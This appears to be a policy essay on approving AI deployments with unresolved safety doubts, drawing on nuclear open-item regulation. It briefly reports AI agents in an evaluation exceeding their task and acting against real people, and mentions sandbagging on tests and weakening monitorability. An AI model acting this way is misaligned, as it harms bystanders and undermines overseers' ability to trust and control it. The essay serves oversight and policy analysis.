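The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably. Under an earlier draft by Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a verifier could not stop a model it found too dangerous, but a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to do so, according to the Washington Examiner piece. The July version required developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they deployed it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office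 of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called that version "a visibility bill at heart". Under a duty to report, a developer could disclose an open doubt and still release the model.

Under the leaked Anthropic draft, the government could block general release of the cyber model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was "imminent", using evidence that the developer largely holds. An open doubt could never be enough by itself, which makes the draft almost the opposite of precaution. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Court review would protect developers from arbitrary refusals, but Congress could keep that protection and require less proof, such as a credible route to catastrophic harm.

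Deadlines can also implicitly shift the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could ship it if CAISI did not finish in time. This resembles the 1938 drug law, except that Kelsey could restart the review period. An understaffed agency would let through the models that were hardest to assess. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* instead suggests that CAISI could hold back models with unacceptably high risks.

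Other proposals concern different moments or different systems:

- A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It deals with danger after release.
- Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws.
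- A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, according to the journalist Maura Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban goes beyond a burden of proof, because no evidence of safety would lift it.

In Britain, the House of Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) covers evidence before release, the power to stop a model, and releases that nobody can reverse. Commons committees can only recommend laws, and the government normally has two months to reply. A regulator that can stop a model later can accept some doubt at launch, but an order to stop does not prevent people from running copies of published weights. The case for making developers prove safety before release is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a model the developer can switch off.

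## Use limits, added safeguards and monitoring as answers to a doubt

A decision-maker who wants neither to block a release nor to accept a doubt as it stands can approve the release with conditions. A use limit narrows the safety case's top claim so that the doubt no longer applies. An added safeguard leaves the doubt unresolved but reduces the harm if it proves correct. Monitoring leaves both the doubt and the possible harm in place, and relies on someone noticing trouble and reversing the release in time. Developers can offer all three together, but each can fail in its own way, so the decision-maker has to check them separately.

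### Limiting the use

Selling the cyber model only to the twenty vetted companies, with fine-tuning switched off, is a use limit. Nobody has refuted the doubt about fine-tuning, but it does not apply to the narrower claim that the model is safe under these limits.

Limiting use answers a doubt only if the limit prevents the uses that the doubt is about. An attacker who cannot fine-tune the model might instead paste a collection of working exploits into the prompt, which the limit does not prevent. Before relying on the limit, the developer should repeat the exercises with exploits in the prompt.

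Use limits leave some doubts unresolved. If reviewers suspect that the model failed its tests on purpose, releasing it to fewer customers would reduce the possible harm, but the test results would be just as doubtful.

The developer also has to enforce the limit. In their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include the defeater that a system may leave its permitted operating conditions without anybody detecting it. They suggest making detection an explicit part of the safety case. For the cyber model, a contract clause would not be enough, and the developer would need to show how it would find out that an employee of a vetted company had sold a login.

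The model itself may also break a use limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported such an incident in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. By October it could resume most of the work. The incident is a good reason to prefer removing a model's access over instructing it not to misuse that access, even if the tests then resemble real attacks less closely.

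A developer can also make a claim easier to support by weakening it. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer may be more confident that the probability of harm above a certain size is under some percentage than that there is no cyber risk. The weaker claim may well be more honest, but rewording it does not change who can use the model, so a decision-maker should check whether the developer has reduced exposure to the risk or only weakened the claim.

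### Adding a safeguard

If the developer wants to keep offering fine-tuning, it can screen customers' training data for attack material. The original subclaim is still unsupported, so the developer needs a new argument for the top claim. It can argue that few attackers could get a fine-tuned copy, even if one would greatly help them. That argument depends on how often the screening fails when the doubt is correct, which may be much more often than on average.

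Suppose there is a 5% chance that the doubt is correct, and the screening tool missed 10% of attack datasets in trials. If the tool's misses are unrelated to the doubt, the chance that the doubt is correct and a given attacker also gets through is 0.5%. But suppose the developer built both the exercises and the screening tool from the same public collection of exploits. The exercises are then least reliable for exploits outside that collection, which are also the ones the tool is most likely to miss. If it misses 60% of them, the chance rises to 3%, even though the tool's trial results are the same.

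Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, which engineers call a common cause failure. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five sensors that each have 90% precision and recall. If their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict reaches 99.1%. Five independent reviewers of training data could achieve something similar. But if one attacker in twenty uses a disguise that fools every reviewer, the developer cannot catch more than 95% of attackers, however many reviewers it adds.

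In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the "guards" that check a learned component, because the guards need higher assurance than the component. By contrast, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI developers now commonly have one language model review another's actions, its written reasoning or both. This may be hard to avoid, since conventional software is poor at judging a plan written in English. But a decision-maker should then find out whether the two models share training data and whether the same trick works on both.

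Adding a safeguard doesn't remove the need to test the whole system. Makers of self-driving cars add independent safety monitors, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the particular car it watches. Likewise, a screening tool that worked with an earlier AI model needs to be tested again with a new one.

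### Detecting and stopping harm in time

Monitoring can answer a doubt only if

detection time + response time < time to serious harm

with both sides measured from the first harmful use. The result can be different for two harms that arise from the same doubt.

Suppose an attacker uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to break into a power company and cuts off the supply six hours later. The developer meets the targets in its safety case by detecting the attack within a day and taking the model offline within another. Meanwhile, fraudsters use other copies to write convincing scam emails that cost victims $1 million a day. The decision-maker regards losses totaling $100 million as serious harm. The fraud is harder to notice, so detection takes 30 days. The developer then spends five days updating the safety case and one day taking the model offline.

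| | Attack on the power company | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 1 day | 30 days |
| Response time | 1 day | 6 days |
| Total | 2 days | 36 days |
| Time to serious harm | 6 hours | 100 days |
| Is monitoring fast enough? | No | Yes, though victims lose $36 million |

The developer would have to be eight times faster to stop the attack on the power company, and even that would leave no margin. One remedy is to let software suspend an account as soon as it detects an attack, and to have people review the decision afterwards. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can trigger both automated safeguards and human review.

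Automatic suspension has to be accurate enough for customers to tolerate it. If customers run 50,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces 500 false alarms a month. Staff who can check 20 a day need 25 days to check them all. If a person has to confirm each alarm before any suspension, this can add 25 days to the detection time.

Average times can also mislead. If detection usually takes 30 days but sometimes takes 120, the fraud will sometimes pass the $100 million mark. A cautious decision-maker should compare slow but plausible detection with fast but plausible harm. The response also has to continue after the model goes offline, because an intruder who has installed a back door at the power company can still use it without the model.

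The developer's logs have to be detailed enough to show whether the monitoring works. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. In their example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell this monitor from one that had missed four dangers. They find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

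It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, a developer that blocks a suspicious customer may never learn whether the customer was an attacker.

### Starting with a small release

A small first release limits the harm from a mistake and produces evidence for a larger one. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer already knows. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failure. If people were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect roughly another 10n hours without failure.

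One way to get the even odds is to treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. The chance of m more hours without failure is then

n / (n + m)

which is 50% for another n hours and only 9% for another 10n.

The calculation with prior confidence extends Rushby's formula for surviving many uses. Let p be the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first n hours. The chance of surviving another kn hours is

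[p + (1 − p)xᵏ⁺¹] / [p + (1 − p)x]

Nobody knows x, but an assessor can use whichever value gives the lowest answer. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, rely on a proof that this kind of worst case gives a conservative prediction. The results look like this:

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Another n hours without failure | Another 10n hours without failure |
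|---|---|---|
| None, all failure rates equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% |
| 95% | at least 99% | at least 96% |

Most of the confidence in the bottom row was there before the n hours of experience, which raise the figure for the next 10n hours by little more than one percentage point.

To start deployment, a decision-maker needs confidence only in the first stage of use, not in the system's whole lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this is how regulators can approve a new aircraft type after a limited number of test flights, since only a few aircraft will fly in the first six months. Experience from each stage then supports confidence in the next, larger one, which engineers call bootstrapping.

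Suppose the cyber model has had 1,000 customer-days of use without an incident, and the developer wants to reach a million. If each stage can be ten times as long as all previous use, three stages are enough. If the developer has no prior confidence and wants a 90% chance of getting through each stage without an incident, each stage can add only a ninth to the total use so far, so the release needs 66 stages. Each stage looks fairly safe, but the chance of completing all 66 without an incident is about one in a thousand. Without prior confidence, then, starting small doesn't make a failure unlikely, but it does make the first failure likely to come before the release is complete.

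Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping for a similar reason. In the abstract of *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He objects likewise to arguments that start from confidence that the software is "probably perfect", and proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. For the cyber model, this could mean expanding the release when somebody answers the fine-tuning doubt, rather than after a month without incidents. That seems the better policy, because an incident-free month may only mean that no attacker has signed up yet.

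Bishop and colleagues are more favourable to bootstrapping, in the right circumstances, and use it for planning. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much more a system can be used before the chance of a mishap passes an accepted limit. Safe operation extends the horizon, but growth uses it up faster. If the horizon is a million sessions and customers run 10,000 a day, it lasts 100 days. If daily use starts at 10,000 sessions but doubles every month, it lasts only about 62 days. A developer with a fast-growing product therefore has to cap growth or gather evidence more quickly.

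An assessor who is already confident that a system is safe may still need a lot of testing to confirm it. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver would still need 69 million fatality-free miles.

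Their basic model treats mishaps as independent events with a constant probability. This approximation is tolerable for rare road accidents but poor for deliberate misuse, because once one attacker finds a way to abuse the cyber model, others can copy it, and the probability of a mishap jumps.

### When the model or its users change

Safe operation is evidence about a particular system in particular conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out how much of that evidence still applies after a change. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer. Difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car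 fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season.

Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide only about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. If the car has completed 200 summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence that it meets the summer safety target from 84.4% to 89.9%. Confidence then levels off with more winter driving.

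That exchange rate is probably too generous for AI. It applies to an unchanged car, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but developers often replace their language models. The calculation also assumes that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones, but a developer that starts with vetted companies and then opens the model to everyone is probably taking on riskier users.

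Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a limited or staged release after changes to a machine-learning component. Koopman warns that using phased deployments to argue that an update is safe exposes the public to the same undue risk as bootstrapping. The two positions are compatible. Sending an update to 1% of customers first limits the harm if the update is bad, but the developer still needs separate evidence that the update is safe.

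### Commitments that reopen the case

A promise to monitor is of little use unless the developer has to act on the results. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products published in 2020, deals with this through safety performance indicators, measurements tied directly to the safety case. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, from leading ones, such as the number of near misses. Near misses are usually far more common than crashes, so a developer can learn from them sooner. Koopman and Wagner reject the traditional practice of waiting for a clear trend in accidents before issuing a recall.

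A developer that follows UL 4600 therefore keeps revising its safety case after launch. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, along the same general lines. For the cyber model, the indicators might look like this:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Result that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects new attacks within a day | Time taken to find simulated attacks that testers launch without warning | Any simulated attack goes unnoticed for more than a day |
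| Screening catches at least 90% of attack datasets | Share of planted datasets that get through | More than 10% get through |
| Only vetted companies use the model | Confirmed use by anyone else | One case |

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer treats both the claim tied to that indicator and the safety case's top claim as unsupported. By simulating attacks, the developer can check how quickly it detects them without waiting for a real attacker, although testers can simulate only attacks they can imagine.

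The commitment also has to specify what happens to the product while the claim is unresolved. If the model stays on sale while managers spend three months discussing a failed test, those three months count toward the response time. Under a better commitment, fine-tuning would be switched off automatically when a test fails, and a named person would have to justify switching it back on.

Koopman and Wagner build a rule for deployment around this kind of feedback. Many people say a self-driving car should have a "positive risk balance", meaning it is safer than a human driver. A developer cannot confirm this before launch, because only large-scale use would produce enough data. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in those records, and there may be many different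 events this rare.

Koopman and Wagner's "positive trust balance" approach allows deployment without conclusive proof of safety if the developer has done as much testing as is practicable, engineered the system rigorously, firmly committed to learning from operation, and built a strong safety culture. The developer must already have good reason to expect acceptable safety at launch, and feedback from operation can then reduce the remaining uncertainty. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject the argument that a developer can launch with low standards because later updates will fix the bugs.

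This distinction applies to the doubt about fine-tuning. If the developer's best estimate is that fine-tuned copies would help attackers very little, monitoring might reasonably make up for the uncertainty in that estimate. But if the developer expects them to help attackers a great deal, a promise to monitor should not change the decision.

Positive trust balance suits cars better than the most capable AI models. A single crash usually harms a few people, and the company can then take its cars off the road. With a model that might help someone disable a power grid, the developer can't safely wait for a first clear failure, so it would have to rely almost entirely on near misses. It would also have to persuade outsiders that its safety culture is strong, even though they can rarely check this.

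### Models that people cannot monitor or recall

Monitoring may become a weaker answer to a doubt as models advance. AISI defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on AISI's own pre-deployment tests of models.

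A developer that could detect misuse of its previous model within a day can't assume the same for the next one. An approval that relies on monitoring should expire when the model changes, and somebody should measure detection times again before renewing it. If detection now takes too long, the developer needs a limit that works even when nobody notices the problem, such as cutting the model off from the internet.

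Use limits, safeguards and monitoring largely fail once a developer has published a model's weights. People who run their own copies can ignore the limits and remove the safeguards without the developer seeing it. The developer can't recall those copies, so it has no response time to put into the timing condition. Somebody else may still stop a slow harm, for example by repairing the software attackers are targeting, but the developer would need evidence that they could do so in time.

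A developer also cannot publish weights gradually, because anyone who receives them can pass them on. If it first offered the model as a hosted service for a year without incidents, that record would be weak evidence about how people would use the published weights. The service's users would have known that the developer could see what they were doing and close their accounts, and it could do neither to people running the weights themselves.

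## How nuclear regulators accept cases with open items

A reactor takes years to go from drawings to full power, and for most of that time it contains no nuclear fuel. Nuclear regulators can therefore approve an early stage while safety questions remain, as long as somebody answers them before they start to matter. Regulators call these questions open items. A hold point is a stage that a company may not pass until it has closed certain items.

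### The British sorting rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) runs a voluntary process, Generic Design Assessment (GDA), to judge a reactor design separately from any application to build it at a particular site. Inspectors examine a sample of the designer's safety case, focusing on the riskiest and most novel parts, and sort the remaining doubts into three grades. The criteria below come from ONR's August 2024 guidance and its final report on Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017).

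| Grade | Criteria | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| GDA issue | The doubt is significant, but someone can resolve it | Someone must resolve it before ONR will consider allowing safety-related construction |
| Assessment finding | The case for the general design is sufficient, but it will need more evidence later | The future operator must resolve it during detailed design, construction or testing |
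| Minor shortfall | The doubt does not undermine confidence in the design or hide its risks, and calls for no design change or further proof | No specific action |

A doubt generally has to meet at least one of six further conditions to count as an assessment finding. The answer may require information about the site, or depend on the operator's design choices, particular features or organisation. It may have to wait until the plant is partly built, or until the design is more detailed than ONR can reasonably expect at this stage. For example, nobody can test a pump's performance on site until the operator has chosen and installed it.

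ONR therefore sorts doubts partly by who can answer them and when, whereas the severity levels in Assurance 2.0 depend only on the risk. ONR's approach makes sense for a machine that does not exist yet, but it also gives a designer a reason to describe an awkward gap as one only the operator can fill. ONR guards against this by requiring that the case for the general design be sufficient without the missing evidence.

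If ONR is largely satisfied but some issues remain, it can grant an interim acceptance that lists them. The designer must first produce a credible plan for resolving each issue, with a timescale. If a shortfall is too serious for that, ONR grants no acceptance at all.

When ONR grants interim acceptance, it says it is confident that a company could build and operate the design safely in Britain, and it names the doubts that someone has to settle first. Interim acceptance does not yet permit anything dangerous, because even with full acceptance the company would still need a site licence and then ONR's consent to start construction.

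### What happened to the issues

ONR gave the AP1000 interim acceptance in 2011 with 51 issues still open. Westinghouse then paused the process until 2014. ONR closed the first issue in October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017, and granted full acceptance three days later. In the closing phase, Westinghouse submitted about 600 documents and answered about 500 questions, and the two organisations held about 1,020 meetings. ONR's work in that phase took almost 6,000 staff days and cost Westinghouse about £11.5 million.

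While closing the 51 issues, ONR recorded 27 minor shortfalls and 112 new assessment findings, bringing total findings for the design to 708. The new findings arose partly because inspectors can close an issue and carry its less significant aspects forward, as ONR's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR Reactor* (2013) explains. Counting only open issues would therefore miss the growth in the future operator's list of work.

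A regulator can legitimately carry part of an issue forward if that part can't be resolved without an operator, a site or a finished component. Neither the designer nor an inspector working alone should decide whether this is the case. For the AP1000, each inspector had to justify closing an issue to a panel of managers, who challenged the reasons and advised on whether the new findings were suitable. The Chief Nuclear Inspector made the final decision on acceptance.

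No operator has yet had to resolve the 708 findings, because nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain. NuGen, which planned to build three in Cumbria, abandoned the project in 2018. Under the current guidance, an acceptance is valid for ten years, after which the designer has to review the whole safety case to renew it.

Regulators had 31 issues to close on the UK EPR, the French design now under construction at Hinkley Point. According to ONR's *Reports detail assessment of new reactor design issues* (2013), they could grant full acceptance in December 2012 only because they had closed all of them. To close the last one, they needed to know that the safety case, the document list and the design description all referred to the same reactor, because they had agreed 82 design changes during the assessment. That issue still left the operator four findings about putting the changes into practice.

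### Why ONR dropped 17 hold points

After the UK EPR assessment, ONR set 17 hold points during construction by which the operator had to close particular findings. The operator's own schedule had only four hold points, which did not match ONR's. ONR called the arrangement unhelpful, held a workshop with the industry and stopped prescribing dates. An operator now proposes when it will resolve each finding and discusses the timing with ONR as part of agreeing the construction schedule.

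The change is mostly sensible, although it sounds like a retreat. A company should resolve a finding about a pump before the first test that depends on the pump, and it knows best when that test will happen because it plans the work. But a company under pressure may put off difficult findings as long as it can, so ONR still has to check that each date falls before the first work the finding could affect.

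ONR has kept its power to stop the whole project at important stages. Its May 2026 statement, *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, explains that a site licence can include legally binding hold points wherever the risk changes significantly, such as at the start of safety-related construction.

The grading rules have barely changed since 2019. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment Guidance to Requesting Parties* (2019) has the same definition of an issue, the same six conditions for a finding and the same requirement for credible plans as the 2024 version. In 2019 ONR also said it expected a separate period for resolving issues to be the exception, so designers were not supposed to plan on interim acceptance.

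The process around those rules is changing faster. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), UK ministers accepted a review's finding that nuclear regulation had become overly cautious and too slow. Two months later, ONR and the environmental regulators said they were working towards assessing designs within two years, and that a single new framework would replace the GDA guidance by spring 2027. They say safety standards will stay the same. They are also tightening the conditions for starting an assessment, because assessments go faster when the design is stable and the documents are complete from the start.

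A reactor designer can now stop the UK's Generic Design Assessment (GDA) before the detailed assessment. It then receives a statement on whether the design is potentially capable of safe operation, as the UK government (2025) explained when GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 reached that point. Other companies skip GDA and apply directly for a site licence. Either way, the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires the equivalent of a detailed assessment before it releases the hold point for construction. Some doubts may therefore stay open longer than they used to, but the significant ones must still be closed before safety-related building work starts.

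### Open items in American licensing

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publish their review of a reactor as a safety evaluation report. An open item is a question that the staff and the applicant have not resolved. A confirmatory item is one they have resolved in principle, although a document or test result has yet to arrive. The staff close both kinds in numbered supplements to the report, and they can turn remaining work into licence conditions, such as a requirement to finish a modification before the reactor exceeds a stated power.

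In March 1976 NRC staff still had more than 60 outstanding issues with the North Anna power station in Virginia, and organised a task force of about 12 project managers to finish their report by June. That October the NRC's independent advisory committee had still not completed its review of several basic matters, including earthquakes, emergency cooling and fire protection. By August 1977 NRC staff had issued seven supplements to the report and needed an eighth.

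Other doubts applied to whole classes of reactor, and no single applicant could settle them. One was water hammer, a sudden pressure surge that can damage pipes. More than 200 incidents had occurred at reactors since 1971, though none had released radioactive material. In January 1978 NRC staff listed 133 of these generic issues. A year later they had classed 17 as "unresolved safety issues", meaning that current safety requirements might be inadequate and that the conditions would probably not be acceptable over a plant's lifetime.

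The NRC therefore had to decide whether it could license a reactor while such an issue was open. An appeal board, which reviewed licensing decisions within the agency, addressed this in November 1977, when Gulf States Utilities wanted to build two reactors at River Bend in Louisiana. Schwencer (1981), in *Request for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues*, quotes the decision. The board did not require a general answer before construction, but it did require the safety evaluation itself to explain how each significant issue affected the reactor in question. It suggested three considerations that might justify going ahead:

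- The applicant has already solved the problem for this reactor.
- There is a reasonable basis for expecting a satisfactory solution before the reactor starts operating.
- The problem will not affect safety until the reactor has run for several years, and if nobody has solved it by then, there will be other ways to avoid undue risk.

In 1978 another appeal board decision, in the North Anna case, extended this to operating licences. An applicant whose reactor is ready to start can hardly rely on a solution expected "before the reactor starts operating", so it needs a solution that already works, a good reason why the problem can wait, or some protection in the meantime.

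The board therefore asked for "a full and detailed explanation" of why North Anna could run with the issues open, including every measure that made up for the missing answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reply Brief, Amicus Curiae* also quotes the board's requirement that the explanation be "at least plausible" and, if it proved correct, adequate to justify operation.

That test requires an explanation that would be enough to justify operation if it were true, so the reasoning has to be complete. But the evidence need only make the explanation plausible, which is much less than Rushby would require. The evidence requirement may be this weak because of how the question arose. According to the transcript of an NRC meeting, the board was reviewing the record on its own initiative, including generic issues that nobody had contested.

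In 1981 Schwencer, the head of an NRC licensing branch, asked the company building the Perry plant in Ohio what research it was doing on each relevant issue, what interim measures it had, and what it would do if the research did not produce the expected result. Few plans for dealing with an open doubt cover that last possibility.

Schwencer enclosed the staff's assessment of the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi as an example. Twelve unresolved issues applied to the plant. For 11 of them, the staff found reasonable assurance that it could operate safely before those issues were resolved. The remaining issue was the forces on a pool of water inside the containment building when relief valves discharge into it. The staff withheld their conclusion on that issue because they had not finished reviewing it.

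### Did the American approach work?

NRC staff put an issue into the generic programme only after deciding that plants could keep running during the study. One criticism is that they reached the conclusion before doing the study. A later finding that a reactor could operate despite the issue was therefore unsurprising. A law-journal note, *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, asked in its subtitle whether the practice was a "Nuclear Shell Game".

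The initial decision could restrict how a plant operated. In 1975, for example, the NRC made some reactors run at reduced power because of wear inside the core. But once an issue was in the programme, the pressure to resolve it could be weak. By July 1980 the staff had a plan for studying "station blackout", the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on it until 1988.

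At least one open issue, the possibility that a reactor would fail to shut down automatically when something went wrong, turned out to be real while reactors were running. It happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Trained operators were one of the protections the NRC had been relying on in the meantime, so the interim justification held up. But it took a near miss to hurry the permanent solution, a rule on such failures that the NRC adopted the following year.

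The appeal boards no longer exist, but people may still cite their decisions as precedent, according to the NRC's *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Practice and Procedure Digest* (2011). The rules for new standard designs are stricter than the River Bend decision. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* explains that applicants for NRC design certification must propose technical solutions to the relevant unresolved issues, and to generic issues of medium or high priority.

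The NRC still lets construction begin before a reactor's design is final. In October 2026 its staff recommended a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at Long Mott in Texas. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) relies on the preliminary design and on reasonable assurance that the final design will meet the same safety basis. Britain's government had told its regulators only the month before to begin assessing the Xe-100 (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). The American rules may soon change, since the NRC has proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

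### Hunterston B

Open items are harder to tolerate in a reactor that is already running, because the hazard is already present and closing the plant is expensive. The two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland had cores made of thousands of graphite bricks, which crack as radiation ages them. These bricks formed the channels for the control rods. EDF, the operator, had to show that even after a severe earthquake the cracked bricks would not shift far enough to stop the rods from entering the core and shutting the reactor down.

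In March 2018 EDF shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection and found more than 350 cracks, which exceeded the limit in the safety case. EDF kept the reactor off and prepared a new case with a higher limit, supported by further inspections, computer models of a damaged core and shaking-table experiments on a scale model. The station also had a second way to shut down the reactors, by injecting nitrogen.

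ONR let EDF run the reactors only for limited periods. In August 2019 it let Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks, run for about four months. A year later it approved about six months of operation for each reactor. It defined these periods by how much energy the core had produced, because cracking depends on exposure to radiation rather than elapsed time. At the end of each period, EDF had to stop the reactor, inspect the graphite and make its case again. The reactors closed permanently in November 2021 and January 2022.

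ONR based its decision on the number of cracks, which inspectors could measure and whose growth they could forecast. It could therefore choose an operating period short enough that the number should stay well below the level EDF had shown to be tolerable. If the forecast was wrong, the next inspection would reveal the error before it grew very large.

The earlier forecasts had been wrong, however. Reactor 3 passed its limit while it was running, and EDF discovered this only after shutting it down. To critics, raising the limit afterwards looked like changing the rules to suit the operator. A limit can properly be raised because of new evidence about how a cracked core behaves, but not because the operator needs to restart, and outsiders could tell which reason applied only by reading the technical case. The reactors ran safely in their final years, but this does not show that ONR was right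 about earthquakes, because no severe one tested the control rods.

### Davis-Besse

The NRC faced a similar choice in 2001 at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Another plant had found cracks around the metal nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. If a crack extended far enough around a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify a delay. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor the following spring.

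NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002, about seven weeks past the deadline. In return, FirstEnergy lowered the reactor's operating temperature, kept backup safety equipment available and assigned an operator to help manage emergency cooling if a leak occurred.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the vessel head beside it. Coolant had been leaking through the crack for years, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained at the bottom. It was holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which it was not designed to do.

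The NRC gave its permission on the assumption that the nozzles would last seven more weeks, which they did. It also relied on what FirstEnergy said about earlier inspections. Deposits of boric acid had blocked a full view of the vessel head during those inspections, and in 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the extension. It agreed to pay $28 million.

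The NRC also reasoned poorly. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for such a decision, had used guidance meant for licence changes, and had not always followed that guidance or recorded how it applied. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general had earlier found that the agency granted the extension in large part to save the company money, although the NRC's chairman disagreed.

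The compensating measures were better than this history suggests. Lowering the temperature was meant to address cracking and would have done little about acid. But the backup cooling equipment and the extra operator would have helped with a leak anywhere, including through the cavity. A safeguard against the consequences of a failure can help even when people have misunderstood the cause, so it is more useful when the doubt is poorly understood.

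Another difference is that EDF inspected the core at Hunterston before running the reactor for a limited time, while FirstEnergy inspected Davis-Besse only after a limited period of operation. A short period of operation limits how much a known problem can grow, but it offers much less protection if nobody knows how bad the problem already is. Inspecting before the end of 2001 would have cost FirstEnergy some revenue, but it would very probably have exposed the cavity.

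### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could likewise attach each open doubt to a stage of deployment. For the cyber model, the stages might be internal use, access for the vetted companies, general release and publication of the weights. The fine-tuning doubt would block general access to fine-tuning but need not block a release without that access. For each doubt, the developer could also answer Schwencer's three questions, including what it will do if the research fails.

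But the early stages are less safe for AI than for reactors. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so a mistake in GDA can still be corrected before anyone is in danger. A trained model can do harm inside the company before deployment, through an employee's misuse or its own actions. The nearest equivalent to approving a reactor's design would be approving a model before training, but nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its training plan as reliably as engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour from its design.

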